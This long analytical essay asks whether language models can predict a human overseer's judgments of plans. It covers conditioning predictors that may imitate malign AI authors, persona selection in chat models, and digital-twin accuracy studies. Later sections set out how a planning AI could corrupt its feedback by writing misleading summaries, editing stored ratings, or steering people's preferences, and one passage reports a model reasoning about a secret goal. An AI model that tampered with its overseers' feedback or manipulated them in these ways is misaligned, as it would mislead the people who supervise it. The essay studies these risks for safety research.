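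Bayes' rule shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the prior probability that an AI wrote a document is 1%. Suppose also that a human author would produce an answer as good as the one requested once in 10,000 cases, and an AI once in 10. The probability of an AI author and such an answer is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. For a human author it is 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099. The posterior probability of an AI author is therefore

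0.001 / (0.001 + 0.000099) ≈ 0.91

The table keeps the AI's rate at one in 10 and changes only how rare the answer is among humans.

| A human would produce such an answer | Posterior probability of an AI author |
|---|---|
| once in 10 cases | 1% |
| once in 100 | 9% |
| once in 1,000 | 50% |
| once in 10,000 | 91% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show when a preference oracle has this problem. Asking for a bare rating barely changes the odds, because anyone can write "0.2" on a form, but asking for considered judgment can change them a great deal. Suppose the page states that Hugh studied the plan for a year, modelled every pipe in the district, and wrote a 300-page assessment in which reviewers found no errors. Few water managers have written anything like that. The more idealised the target, the less it resembles anything a person has written, and some proposals go as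 far as predicting what someone would conclude after centuries of reflection.

The 91% is the probability that the author is an AI, malign or not. If one in a hundred such AIs is malign, the probability of a malign author is about 0.9%. That is small for one answer, but a planner may ask about millions of plans. Even a benign AI might care more than Hugh does about household bills and give the drainage 0.6 in good faith.

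Hubinger and colleagues point out that the third premise doesn't require examples of malign AI in the training data. The model only needs to represent the possibility, as people already can. It doesn't need to be superintelligent either. They compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and say it would be unwise to trust that researcher's advice. This is a good reason not to rely on the model's answer, but it doesn't show how much damage the answer would do, since an imitator's cunning is limited by its own abilities. For most of the paper they assume that reading such an output is always fatal. That is a cautious assumption for planning, and the case for the fourth premise is weaker than the case for the second.

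A prompt also becomes less safe as the evidence it describes becomes less likely, because a powerful enough AI could have faked that evidence. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a forum post written under Hubinger's mentorship, therefore sets the probability of the evidence at 1 if such an AI exists. If the evidence would arise naturally with probability x, seeing it multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by 1/x. For example, if the model's prior odds that such an AI already exists are one to a million, a prompt describing a one-in-a-million event would bring the odds to even.

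### Whether a chat model still predicts authors

The first premise fits a model fresh from pretraining, but a designer would probably use a chat model. Developers make chat models by post-training, which is further training on dialogues, often with the reward models described earlier. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model trained on human feedback would still be predicting authors.

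In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that to a large extent it would. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and it also began expressing a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This didn't happen when they trained it on the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code. The difference makes sense if training changes the model's estimate of what sort of character is replying, because writing insecure code on request is not a sign of malice.

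Chat models also sometimes behave like characters from their training text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors". When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal. A predictor that identifies the author as an AI may therefore fill in details about that AI from fiction.

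Studies of the models' internal states support the same conclusion. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped these states for different characters and found that, in several models, the main direction of variation aligned with the difference between the default Assistant and the other characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from a model partway through pretraining and found that adding them to the fully post-trained versions still changed their behavior. Post-training seems to keep the characters learned in pretraining but give much more weight to one, which *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls a "privileged persona".

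This makes the 1% prior far too low for a preference oracle. The author of a chat model's reply is an AI almost by definition. If someone asks how Hugh would rate the plan, the Assistant gives its own estimate of his rating. That may be adequate, but only if the Assistant knows enough about Hugh and its own preferences don't affect the estimate.

One of Marks and colleagues' experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect a chat model's predictions of what a human will write. In the text, a user says that a coin flip will decide between two tasks. Heads means a harmless question about dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text stops just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it systematically favoured the outcome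 leading to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it came from typically gave each side about 50%. If ratings behave similarly, a predictor might understate Hugh's approval of a plan that the Assistant dislikes, though the experiment didn't test this. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are generating text themselves, while pretrained models cannot.

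They can, however, take on other characters when told to. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analysed 145,090 posts and comments by language-model agents with assigned personas. Among the 43 personas with at least 25 texts, a classifier picked the right one from the text alone 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% by chance. A classifier trained and tested only on text from the model Gemma reached 50.8%. But a classifier can recognise a persona from its favourite subjects, so these results don't show that an agent playing Hugh would rate plans as he does. Testing that requires comparing agents' answers with real people's.

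Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training only updates a predictor's beliefs about the author, and they are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. They work at Anthropic, and many of their examples come from its models. Still, the evidence supports a weaker form of the first premise, in which the model continues to infer an author after post-training but now strongly favours one.

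### Changing what the training data say about AI

If a model learns how AIs behave from its training text, changing that text should change the model's behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs in high-stakes situations chose well for one model and badly for the other.

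They told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in scenarios about deception, shutdown or gaining power. They had based the synthetic documents on one set of scenarios and left a second set out of them. The table shows how often each model, before any post-training, chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers.

| Training text about AI | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-out scenarios |
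|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out column is the better test, because the models had read thousands of documents about each situation in the other column. In the held-out scenarios, good examples helped a lot and bad ones did no harm. After identical post-training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about aligned AIs still chose badly in 9% of the scenarios the documents covered, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

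After post-training, the model given extra documents about misaligned AIs behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, which would be surprising if models simply copied the AIs they had read about. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. The evidence is limited because they could not afford to repeat the training runs, and because the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

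Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, put the desired character into the training text by inserting short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the documents. A special marker introduced each reflection and later introduced the Assistant's replies. Their larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

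The two experiments gave different results on timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding the documents in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with misaligned choices after post-training at 15.2% for late addition and 13.2% for addition throughout. Minder and colleagues found that late reflections were enough to make a model resist users' attempts to get round its safety training, but did little for its values. On moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, starting early beat starting late by about 4 percentage points in their smaller models and 19 in the larger ones. Part of the difference between the studies may come from the tests, since Tice and colleagues compared timings on scenarios that their documents covered. The gains in Minder and colleagues' study shrank when post-training didn't match the character from pretraining.

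Neither method makes an AI author less likely. In the example with the 91% posterior, better training text might reduce the share of malign AIs among the possible authors, but the answer would still probably come from an AI rather than Hugh.

### Safeguards and their costs

Adding evidence of a human author, such as a date from before AI systems could write well, makes human authorship more likely. Suppose one human document in 50 carries a date from the 1990s, but only one AI document in 100,000 does, because of a labelling mistake. If dates and quality are independent, adding such a date divides the odds of an AI author by 2,000 and cuts the probability from 91% to about 0.5%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest correctly labelling every training document with its date and web address, so that the model learns to rely on the labels.

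However, Hugh's plan is for this August, so a page dated 1995 that discusses it conflicts with the model's training data, and the model may treat the page as fiction or as a forgery by an AI. Training only on old text would avoid the conflict but leave the model without information about the town's present hospital. Signed statements that Hugh wrote the page would help only to the extent that nobody else could produce them, and his deputy, who had his login, might have been able to.

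Designers could also describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues consider a solar flare, the destruction of chip factories, and a nuclear war that some researchers survive. But each event is improbable, so describing one raises the odds that a manipulative AI faked the evidence. None of these scenarios can lower the probability of such an AI below the model's estimate of the chance that one already exists.

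A simpler safeguard is to ask for less. A prompt that requests only what an ordinary person might write gives the model little evidence of an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues propose trying increasingly demanding prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve, because harder prompts would then add risk without adding quality. For Hugh, this means predicting the rating he would give after an afternoon's work and a call to the hospital. The town loses any conclusions he might have reached after a century of thought, but it keeps the correction about the tanks. This seems a good trade for a preference oracle, since human approval is supposed to set the standard.

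Splitting a hard question into many ordinary ones recovers some of the lost ability if people can combine the answers themselves. Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding one answer into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight looks even less like human work. This is a problem for Christiano's version of considered judgment, which relies on consulting earlier answers. Asking more questions also adds risk. If each answer independently has a 0.9% chance of coming from a malign author, 110 answers will include about one such answer on average.

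Developers could instead try to remove AI-written text from the training data so that the model learns never to predict an AI author. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, because even a few AI texts would give the model reason to predict more. Nobody knows how to ensure that the model learns the intended lesson from the filtering, and a malign AI could evade the filter by getting humans to write its text. Filtering can also reduce the model's ability. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, whether humans or AIs had written it, average scores on seven standard tests fell only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered scores more, by between 2 and 4 percentage points.

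### Planning on Hugh's behalf

A predictor can pursue the wrong aim even when it correctly identifies whose answer it should predict. Suppose it has to predict the drought plan that Hugh would write after two weeks of work. Patterns from his past forms might be enough to predict an answer he gives in a minute, but over two weeks Hugh would choose which calculations to run and which options to drop. To predict the result, the predictor has to make similar choices, so it must be able to plan. It might do this by guessing what Hugh is trying to achieve and then working out how to achieve it.

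The model may be better at planning than at guessing Hugh's aims. If it learned from wet winters that he wants to keep costs low without running the town dry, its plans will match his plans every winter. But in August it will drain the north basin. Better planning makes the error worse, because a skilled planner with this aim may also find savings so harsh that Hugh would never have thought of them. This differs from a malign hypothesis because nothing in the model has to be trying to deceive anyone.

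A model may be able to predict a planner without designers building one in, just as models learn to predict the weather without built-in weather, but it can also learn to plan during training without anyone designing it to. A stronger objection is that training favours accuracy, so it should favour a version of the model that has Hugh's aims right over one that has them wrong. But the winter forms fit both versions equally well, so the model would need to see a summer plan that Hugh had written himself to tell them apart. Evidence that he wrote the page wouldn't help, because the model already identifies him as the author.

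## How well language models predict real people's judgments

A model can correctly treat Hugh as the author of a form and still have too little information about him to fill it in as he would. Social scientists and market researchers face the same problem with digital twins, which are language models given information about one real person and asked to answer new questions as that person. They want twins because surveys are slow and expensive. Their tests of twins are useful here because they compare a model's predictions with the real person's answers.

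Much of the evidence comes from one public data set, *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025). It contains the answers of 2,058 people in the United States to 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. Researchers make a "twin" of a person by putting that person's answers into a language model's prompt, leaving out the answers the model has to predict. In the first tests, the twins were about 72% accurate. When people answered the same questions again, their new answers predicted their earlier ones with about 82% accuracy, so the twins were 88% as accurate as the people themselves.

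### How much the personal details add

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that those first tests did not compare the twins with simpler predictors. They recruited 1,784 of the same people for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with about 500 of the person's earlier answers in its prompt. To measure accuracy, the team divided the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The team also calculated the correlation across people, which is high when people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

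| Predictor | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629, because two answers on the same short scale are usually fairly close. A model that knows nothing about the person scores 0.734, and giving it 500 of the person's earlier answers adds only 0.014. The gain over giving it 14 demographic facts instead is too small to distinguish from chance. The earlier answers do help the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 means that its predictions account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Results were similar with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.232.

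Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, found that a language model predicted people's survey answers much better from personal details than from demographics alone. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also filled in surveys, then repeated them two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each participant's exact answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The model matched 60.4% of answers when it had only demographics, and 72.8% when it had the interview and the person's other survey answers. When participants repeated the survey, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

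The full twins' 72.8% is 92% of human consistency, but giving everyone the sample's most common answer would match 59.3%, or 75% of human consistency, without using any information about the person. The full twins closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the retest figure, and the demographic twins closed about a twentieth.

A predictor's accuracy can also exceed the retest figure. If Hugh approves a certain kind of repair 80% of the time, at random, two of his answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A predictor that always outputs "approve" will be right 80% of the time. So a predictor could match Hugh's consistency and still miss a lot that is predictable about his judgments.

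The two studies used different models and measures, so it is hard to say exactly why their results differ. One likely reason is that the new questions were closer to the old ones in Park and colleagues' study. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview or with each other, but they still predicted social attitudes from a long conversation about a person's life and views. Peng and colleagues used new experiments on subjects that the twins' data often didn't cover. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, and the interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions of their choices. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographics alone, compared with 0.21 for people's own repeat choices.

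The study closest to Hugh's situation concerns professionals who gave the same kind of judgment for years. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026) used a quarterly survey that asks chief financial officers (CFOs) to rate their optimism about the U.S. economy from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 predicted 6,075 answers from 1,218 public companies between 2002 and 2025. It received a company profile, up to 12 of the CFO's earlier answers and its own earlier forecasts for that CFO. It could also search the web but was told to ignore anything published after the survey date.

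The predictions explained 10% of the variation among people with no earlier answers on file, 33% among those with one to three, and 49% among those with four or more. Because these groups contain different people, the team also predicted a single set of 3,594 answers with different parts of the prompt removed. The company profile and web search together explained about 10% of the variation, the person's history alone explained 31%, and the full prompt explained 38%. The study has no retest baseline to show how consistently people repeat their own answers. The model did more than repeat people's last answers, because its predictions were still informative after the team controlled for those answers.

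This is the most encouraging result for a preference oracle, since Hugh's office has thousands of his ratings on file. But the benefit depends on him continuing to supply them. Graham and colleagues expect the predictions would get worse if the officers stopped answering the survey. They also found a much weaker fit when the model predicted the officers' forecasts of their own companies' revenue growth, with its predictions explaining 7% of the variation.

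### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Suppose that, of a hundred water managers, fifty would rate the August drainage at 0.2 and fifty at 0.8. A predictor that outputs 0.5 for all of them gets the average right but is wrong by 0.3 about every manager. A predictor that swaps the two groups' ratings gets both the average and the spread right but is wrong by 0.6 about every manager. Someone who compared only the overall sets of predicted and actual ratings, without matching each prediction to its manager, would miss the second predictor's errors.

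*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that the model most accurate about people's average view was less accurate than most of the others about individuals' views. The study asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, on a five-point scale. Participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six models predicted each person's second answer from their first answer, the comments, their familiarity with the topic, their demographics and their personality. GPT-5-Mini's average prediction was within about 0.01 points of people's average answer, the closest of the six, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. But its predictions for individuals were off by 0.82 points on average, the second-worst result. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview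 had the smallest average error for individuals, at 0.64 points.

When the models had to guess a person's first view from the person's other details, all six made systematic errors in predicting the second view. In tests on three of the models, removing demographics and personality from the prompt made no consistent difference. As with the financial officers, a person's earlier answer to the same question helped prediction more than a description of the person.

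A high correlation can also be misleading if it compares questions instead of people. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used the Twin-2K-500 data to test six models on 17 tasks, and the models' average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. The correlation between a model's answers and the real answers was medium to large across questions for a single person, but mostly below 0.30 across people for a single question, where it was no better than chance on about half the tasks. The correlation across questions can be high just because nearly everyone agrees with some statements more than others, which a model can predict without any information about the individual.

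Zhang and Ma also tested whether personality questions measured the same traits in twins as in people. If agreeing with "I worry a lot" is strong evidence of anxiety in people, it should be equally strong evidence in their twins. None of their comparisons passed this test, called metric invariance, and more than half of the questions differed significantly between people and twins. A twin can therefore get a personality score similar to its human counterpart's even when its answers are related to each other differently.

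### Errors that lean in one direction

Some errors don't cancel even in a large group. Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in their twins:

1. The twins differed too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model told nothing about the person (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own (0.252).
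2. They relied on stereotypes. The average gap between a full twin and one built from demographics alone was only 0.132.
3. They represented some people better than others, with higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
4. They leaned towards certain opinions. Compared with their human counterparts, they gave answers that were more trusting of other people, more favourable to regulating fees, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
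5. They were too rational and too well informed. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to show perfect knowledge.

Better information reduces some of these problems. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions and found that combining interviews with surveys roughly halved seven of them, including the lack of variety. The combination did not make the twins' choices in the economic games less rational.

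Zhang and Ma found that language models can show far more knowledge and rationality than people do. People's guesses about the number of African countries usually drift towards any number they have just seen, but Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a scenario about whether to accept a vaccine, about 45% of people typically refuse, while five of the models refused in between 0.2% and 9.4% of cases. The models each reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 biases found in the human sample, and even these matches may partly reflect memorization. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins showed a strong preference for the default option in a famous experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the famous one.

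Extra knowledge makes a model worse at predicting what Hugh will enter on the form, but it may help the model predict his considered judgment. Even then, the model could go wrong in the vaccine example, because some of the people who refuse may believe, after careful thought, that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. A model that accepts the vaccine on their behalf has changed their values, and Mindermann and Armstrong showed that values can't be told apart from mistakes by behaviour alone.

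### Models as judges of arguments and ideas

Designers often use language models as judges, so it matters whether a model's judgments of what is convincing match those of the person it stands in for. Pohl and colleagues asked participants to rank the three comments they had read by how convincing they were, and had six models predict each person's ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the average agreement between the actual and predicted rankings was between −0.04 and 0.02 for each model.

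This is partly because people disagreed so much that there was little common ranking to predict. But each model also tended to favour the same comments whichever person it was imitating. This shows that the models applied their own taste, though not that people's taste is better. A predictor that applied its own taste when imitating Hugh would misjudge which arguments he finds persuasive.

Models may also misjudge how easily people change their minds. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) used models to simulate 341 people based on their demographics and personality, and found that the models moved towards other people's opinions more readily than the participants did. In Pohl and colleagues' experiment, the models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

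A text's origin can also affect the judgment. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, twins rated the creativity of ideas lower when the ideas came from humans. If Hugh's predictor had this bias, it would favour the AI planner's proposals over an engineer's equally good ones. The twins were reacting to the source, so the result doesn't establish that models prefer model-written text when they aren't told who wrote it. Peng and colleagues also found lower correlations for outcomes that asked for a positive or negative evaluation, as an approval rating does.

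Describing the judge in the prompt can even reverse the predicted verdict. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked simulated clients to assess two revisions of a business contract. The clients accepted one revision more often than the other by 17 percentage points when the prompt described them, but less often by 16 points when it did not. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and because no real clients took part, the study cannot show which verdict was closer to real clients' judgment.

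### When a prediction can replace a human answer

For a survey, a twin doesn't need to be right about everyone. Suppose the town council wants to know the average rating that residents would give the August drainage. It asks 100 residents, whose average is 0.60, while their twins average 0.70. Twins of 10,000 other residents average 0.72. The twins seem to overrate the plan by 0.10, so the council can subtract this and estimate 0.62. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and its general form is

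estimate = λ × T + (h − λ × t)

Here T is the twins' average for the people nobody asked, h is the average human answer, and t is the twins' average for the people who gave those answers. The weight on the predictions, λ, is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1 the estimate is 0.62, and with λ = 0 the council ignores the twins and reports 0.60.

The correction removes the twins' average error, but the predictions make the estimate more precise only if they track how individuals' answers differ. If there are many more twins than human answers, the best choice of λ reduces the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. With ρ = 0.2 the reduction is 4%, so 100 human answers give about as precise an estimate as 104 would without the twins. With ρ = 0.7 the reduction is 49%, and 100 answers are about as precise as 196.

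In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning to define statistical substitutability. Twins can substitute for some of the people in a study if the estimate from the twins and the remaining people is valid and at least as precise as the estimate from the full human sample. Replacing 10 of every 100 people requires a correlation above about 0.32 (ρ² > 0.1), and replacing half requires one above about 0.71.

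Wang and colleagues applied this test to 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, each comparing answers to two versions of a question. They subtracted the average answer for each version before calculating the correlation, so that predicting only the average effect would not raise it. The median correlation was 0.03 and the highest was 0.26. At the experiments' actual sizes, the twins could not have replaced a tenth of the participants in any of them.

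The framing experiment tested whether people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for their twins, so by the usual standard the twins had reproduced the finding. But the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.003, so the twins gave no information about which people would answer above or below the average. In the experiment with the highest correlation, however, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues then tried questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing a person's party should help. The best of six models reached an average correlation of 0.22.

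Prediction is harder when an experiment tests something new and there are no human answers yet. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) sets out two conditions under which a model's answers can still reveal the effect on people. The experimenter uses cases with human answers to learn how to convert the model's answers into human ones, then applies that conversion to the new case.

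The first condition, surrogacy, is that once you know the model's answer and the person's characteristics, the version the person saw gives you no further information about their answer. Suppose the predicted rating of a plan falls from 0.9 to 0.7 if its summary mentions either noise or the hospital. Hugh's rating would fall to 0.7 because of the noise but to 0.2 because of the hospital. No rule for converting predictions into Hugh's ratings can get both right, because the prediction is 0.7 in both cases. If only the hospital produced a prediction of 0.7, the designer could learn that it corresponds to a rating of 0.2, and the predictor would be useful despite being wrong.

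The other condition, comparability, is that the same conversion must hold both in the cases used to learn it and in the cases where the experimenter applies it. For example, a conversion learned from Hugh's winter ratings may not hold in August.

Persson and colleagues tested their method on a public archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. The effect in the model's unconverted answers was only 39% as large as the effect in people, and a flexible conversion learned from human data closed the gap. But they conclude that nobody can generally verify the method's conditions for a new intervention without collecting human answers to it. The conditions are also hardest to justify where models would save the most work. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) similarly recommends checking a model against people before using it to estimate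 averages, and cautions that passing the check does not show that the model can simulate individuals.

### From survey twins to Hugh's predictor

Most twin studies test whether a model can tell people apart, but Hugh's predictor has to distinguish between plans as one person would judge them. If all competent water managers agreed about a plan, predicting a typical manager's judgment would be good enough. The low correlations matter for plans where Hugh disagrees with the typical manager, for instance because of his rule about the hospital. Suppose the typical manager would rate the drainage 0.9, Hugh would rate it 0.2, and the predicted rating is 0.55, halfway between them. A planner that carries out anything rated above 0.5 would drain the basin.

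This pull seems to be strongest where the model knows least about the person, so a designer probably couldn't correct it by making the same adjustment for every plan. In Graham and colleagues' study, the predictions varied 90% as much as the real answers for officers with earlier answers on file, but only 26% as much for first-time respondents. Hugh's predictor would therefore be most likely to predict a typical manager's view instead of his own when the plan is unlike any he has rated.

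A designer can reduce random variation between runs of the model by averaging several runs, but this would help little, because differences between runs accounted for only about 4% of the variation in Graham and colleagues' forecasts. The planner carries out the plans with the highest predicted ratings, and those predictions are disproportionately overestimates. Overestimates and underestimates would cancel out if the town cared only about the average rating of a thousand plans.

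Running a model more times does not stop it from favouring typical answers and certain opinions, or from knowing more than the people it predicts. Past ratings can help correct a constant error, but they cannot supply missing information about the person. When Zhang and Ma adjusted the average answer to each personality question, the twins' average scores matched people's, but the correlations for individual questions hardly changed.

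These studies score models against people's survey answers, so they don't show how well a model predicts considered judgment. Pohl and colleagues came closest by measuring views before and after reading, but their participants read only three comments per topic. The studies also report average performance on questions that researchers chose, which is little evidence of how well a model would predict Hugh's judgment of the rare plans he would firmly refuse, or of plans that a planner selected for their high predicted ratings.

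A more direct test would have professionals like Hugh rate several hundred plans at their usual speed, then spend days checking a random sample of them. The predictor would see only the quick ratings and have to predict the checked ones. The quick ratings would be the baseline, because a predictor that comes no closer to Hugh's checked ratings than his quick ones do adds only speed to his judgment.

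## When the system being judged influences the judgment

Tests of digital twins take people's answers as given and measure how closely a model matches them. But the planner influences the ratings Hugh gives, which later train the predictor, because it writes the summaries he reads and its plans change the town he lives in.

### True and observed feedback

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe the problem with two versions of the same feedback. In state s, a learning system sends its overseer a query k, which asks how much he approves of some action. The true feedback is his actual approval:

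D = δ(s, k)

Meanwhile the system acts, and its action brings about a new state s′. It then receives the observed feedback:

D̃ = c(s′, k, D)

The corruption function, c, describes what happens to the feedback before the system receives it. If nothing interferes, D̃ equals D. The feedback is corrupted if the system's own actions make the two differ.

For the August drainage, D is 0.2. After reading the planner's misleading summary, Hugh enters 0.9, and the planner never receives the 0.2. Training that rewards high ratings can only reward high values of D̃, so here it rewards the misleading summary. No training method can work for every possible c. If c replaced the feedback in every state with the same number, the ratings would contain no information about what Hugh approves of.

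The notation doesn't specify what counts as true feedback. The function δ takes the state as an input, and the state includes Hugh. Suppose a year of messages about wasted money has changed what he wants. His new rating could then count as true feedback in the new state, with no corruption. Uesato and colleagues want to exclude this, because one of their examples is an assistant that gradually makes its user easier to satisfy. D stands for Hugh's approval, so to exclude this case a designer has to decide which version of Hugh it refers to, such as Hugh before the messages started.

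### How an action can reach the rating

The planner can raise its rating without improving its plan by changing Hugh's preferences, what he sees, the records, or the predictor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such cases with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. A system can gain from influencing something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward.

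| What the planner changes | Causal path to the reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The water supply, as intended | action → water supply → Hugh's judgment → rating | It finds a cheap repair that keeps the hospital supplied |
| Hugh's preferences | action → what Hugh wants → rating | Its messages about waste leave him caring less about emergencies |
| What Hugh sees | action → summary → Hugh's beliefs → rating | Its summary omits the hospital |
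| The records or the predictor | action → stored ratings or model → predicted rating | It changes a stored 0.2 to 0.9 |

These routes need different protections. An audit of the database would reveal the edited rating, and an independent engineer's summary would mention the hospital, but neither would undo a change in what Hugh wants. He might also change his mind after reading the prediction, which is a separate problem. A planner that finds plans the predictor overrates, without altering Hugh or the data, uses none of these routes.

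Everitt and colleagues caution that a diagram can show only the absence of an incentive. If no path runs through Hugh's preferences, the planner gains nothing by changing them, but if one does, the planner might gain. Even a planner with nothing to gain could change them by accident. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, therefore separates instrumental control incentives, where a system can increase its expected reward by influencing something, from impact incentives, which also include side effects.

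Everitt and colleagues illustrate changes to the records with a small grid on which an agent is supposed to collect diamonds. Its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, but the agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that simply maximises its reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. In a second version, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera and get a reward without collecting any diamonds.

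### Why easier preferences pay better

Suppose a designer tells an AI system to satisfy human preferences, and the system learns what they are while it acts. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. If the system's actions affect which preferences it has to satisfy, it can score higher by steering people towards the easier ones.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this argument with a child who asks a parent what career to pursue. The answer from whichever parent the child asks determines which career the child is rewarded for pursuing. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child would earn a reward of 10 for pursuing banking and 1 for pursuing medicine. If the child already knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, asking the mother earns ten times as much. The child seems to be learning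 a goal, but is actually choosing it by deciding which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the system's behaviour can change, on average, which reward function it learns. Being uninfluenceable is a stronger requirement than being unriggable. In an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the system can discover but not alter.

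A chess example shows why averages aren't enough. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if its side loses. White's victory is still rewarded half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

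A thought experiment applies the argument to human preferences. An AI system can either force heroin on a person or leave the person alone. The system assumes that people have fixed preferences and act rationally on them. Its prior assigns a 45% probability to the person mildly wanting to avoid heroin and 45% to the person strongly wanting to avoid it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the expected value is at most −1.15 for forcing the drug and at least 1.15 for leaving the person alone, so the system leaves the person alone.

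The system then learns how people actually behave. A person forced to take heroin desperately seeks more, while a person left alone mildly avoids it. Given the system's assumptions, the only hypothesis that fits both facts is that the person strongly wants heroin if forced to take it and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. On that hypothesis, forcing the drug on the person is worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth 1, so the system forces it on them.

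More accurate predictions made this system behave worse. It also treated the person's preferences as fixed throughout, so it didn't count anything it did as manipulation. It mistakenly treated craving as evidence of what the person had wanted all along. More observation wouldn't correct that mistake, because behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's wants from their errors, as Mindermann and Armstrong showed.

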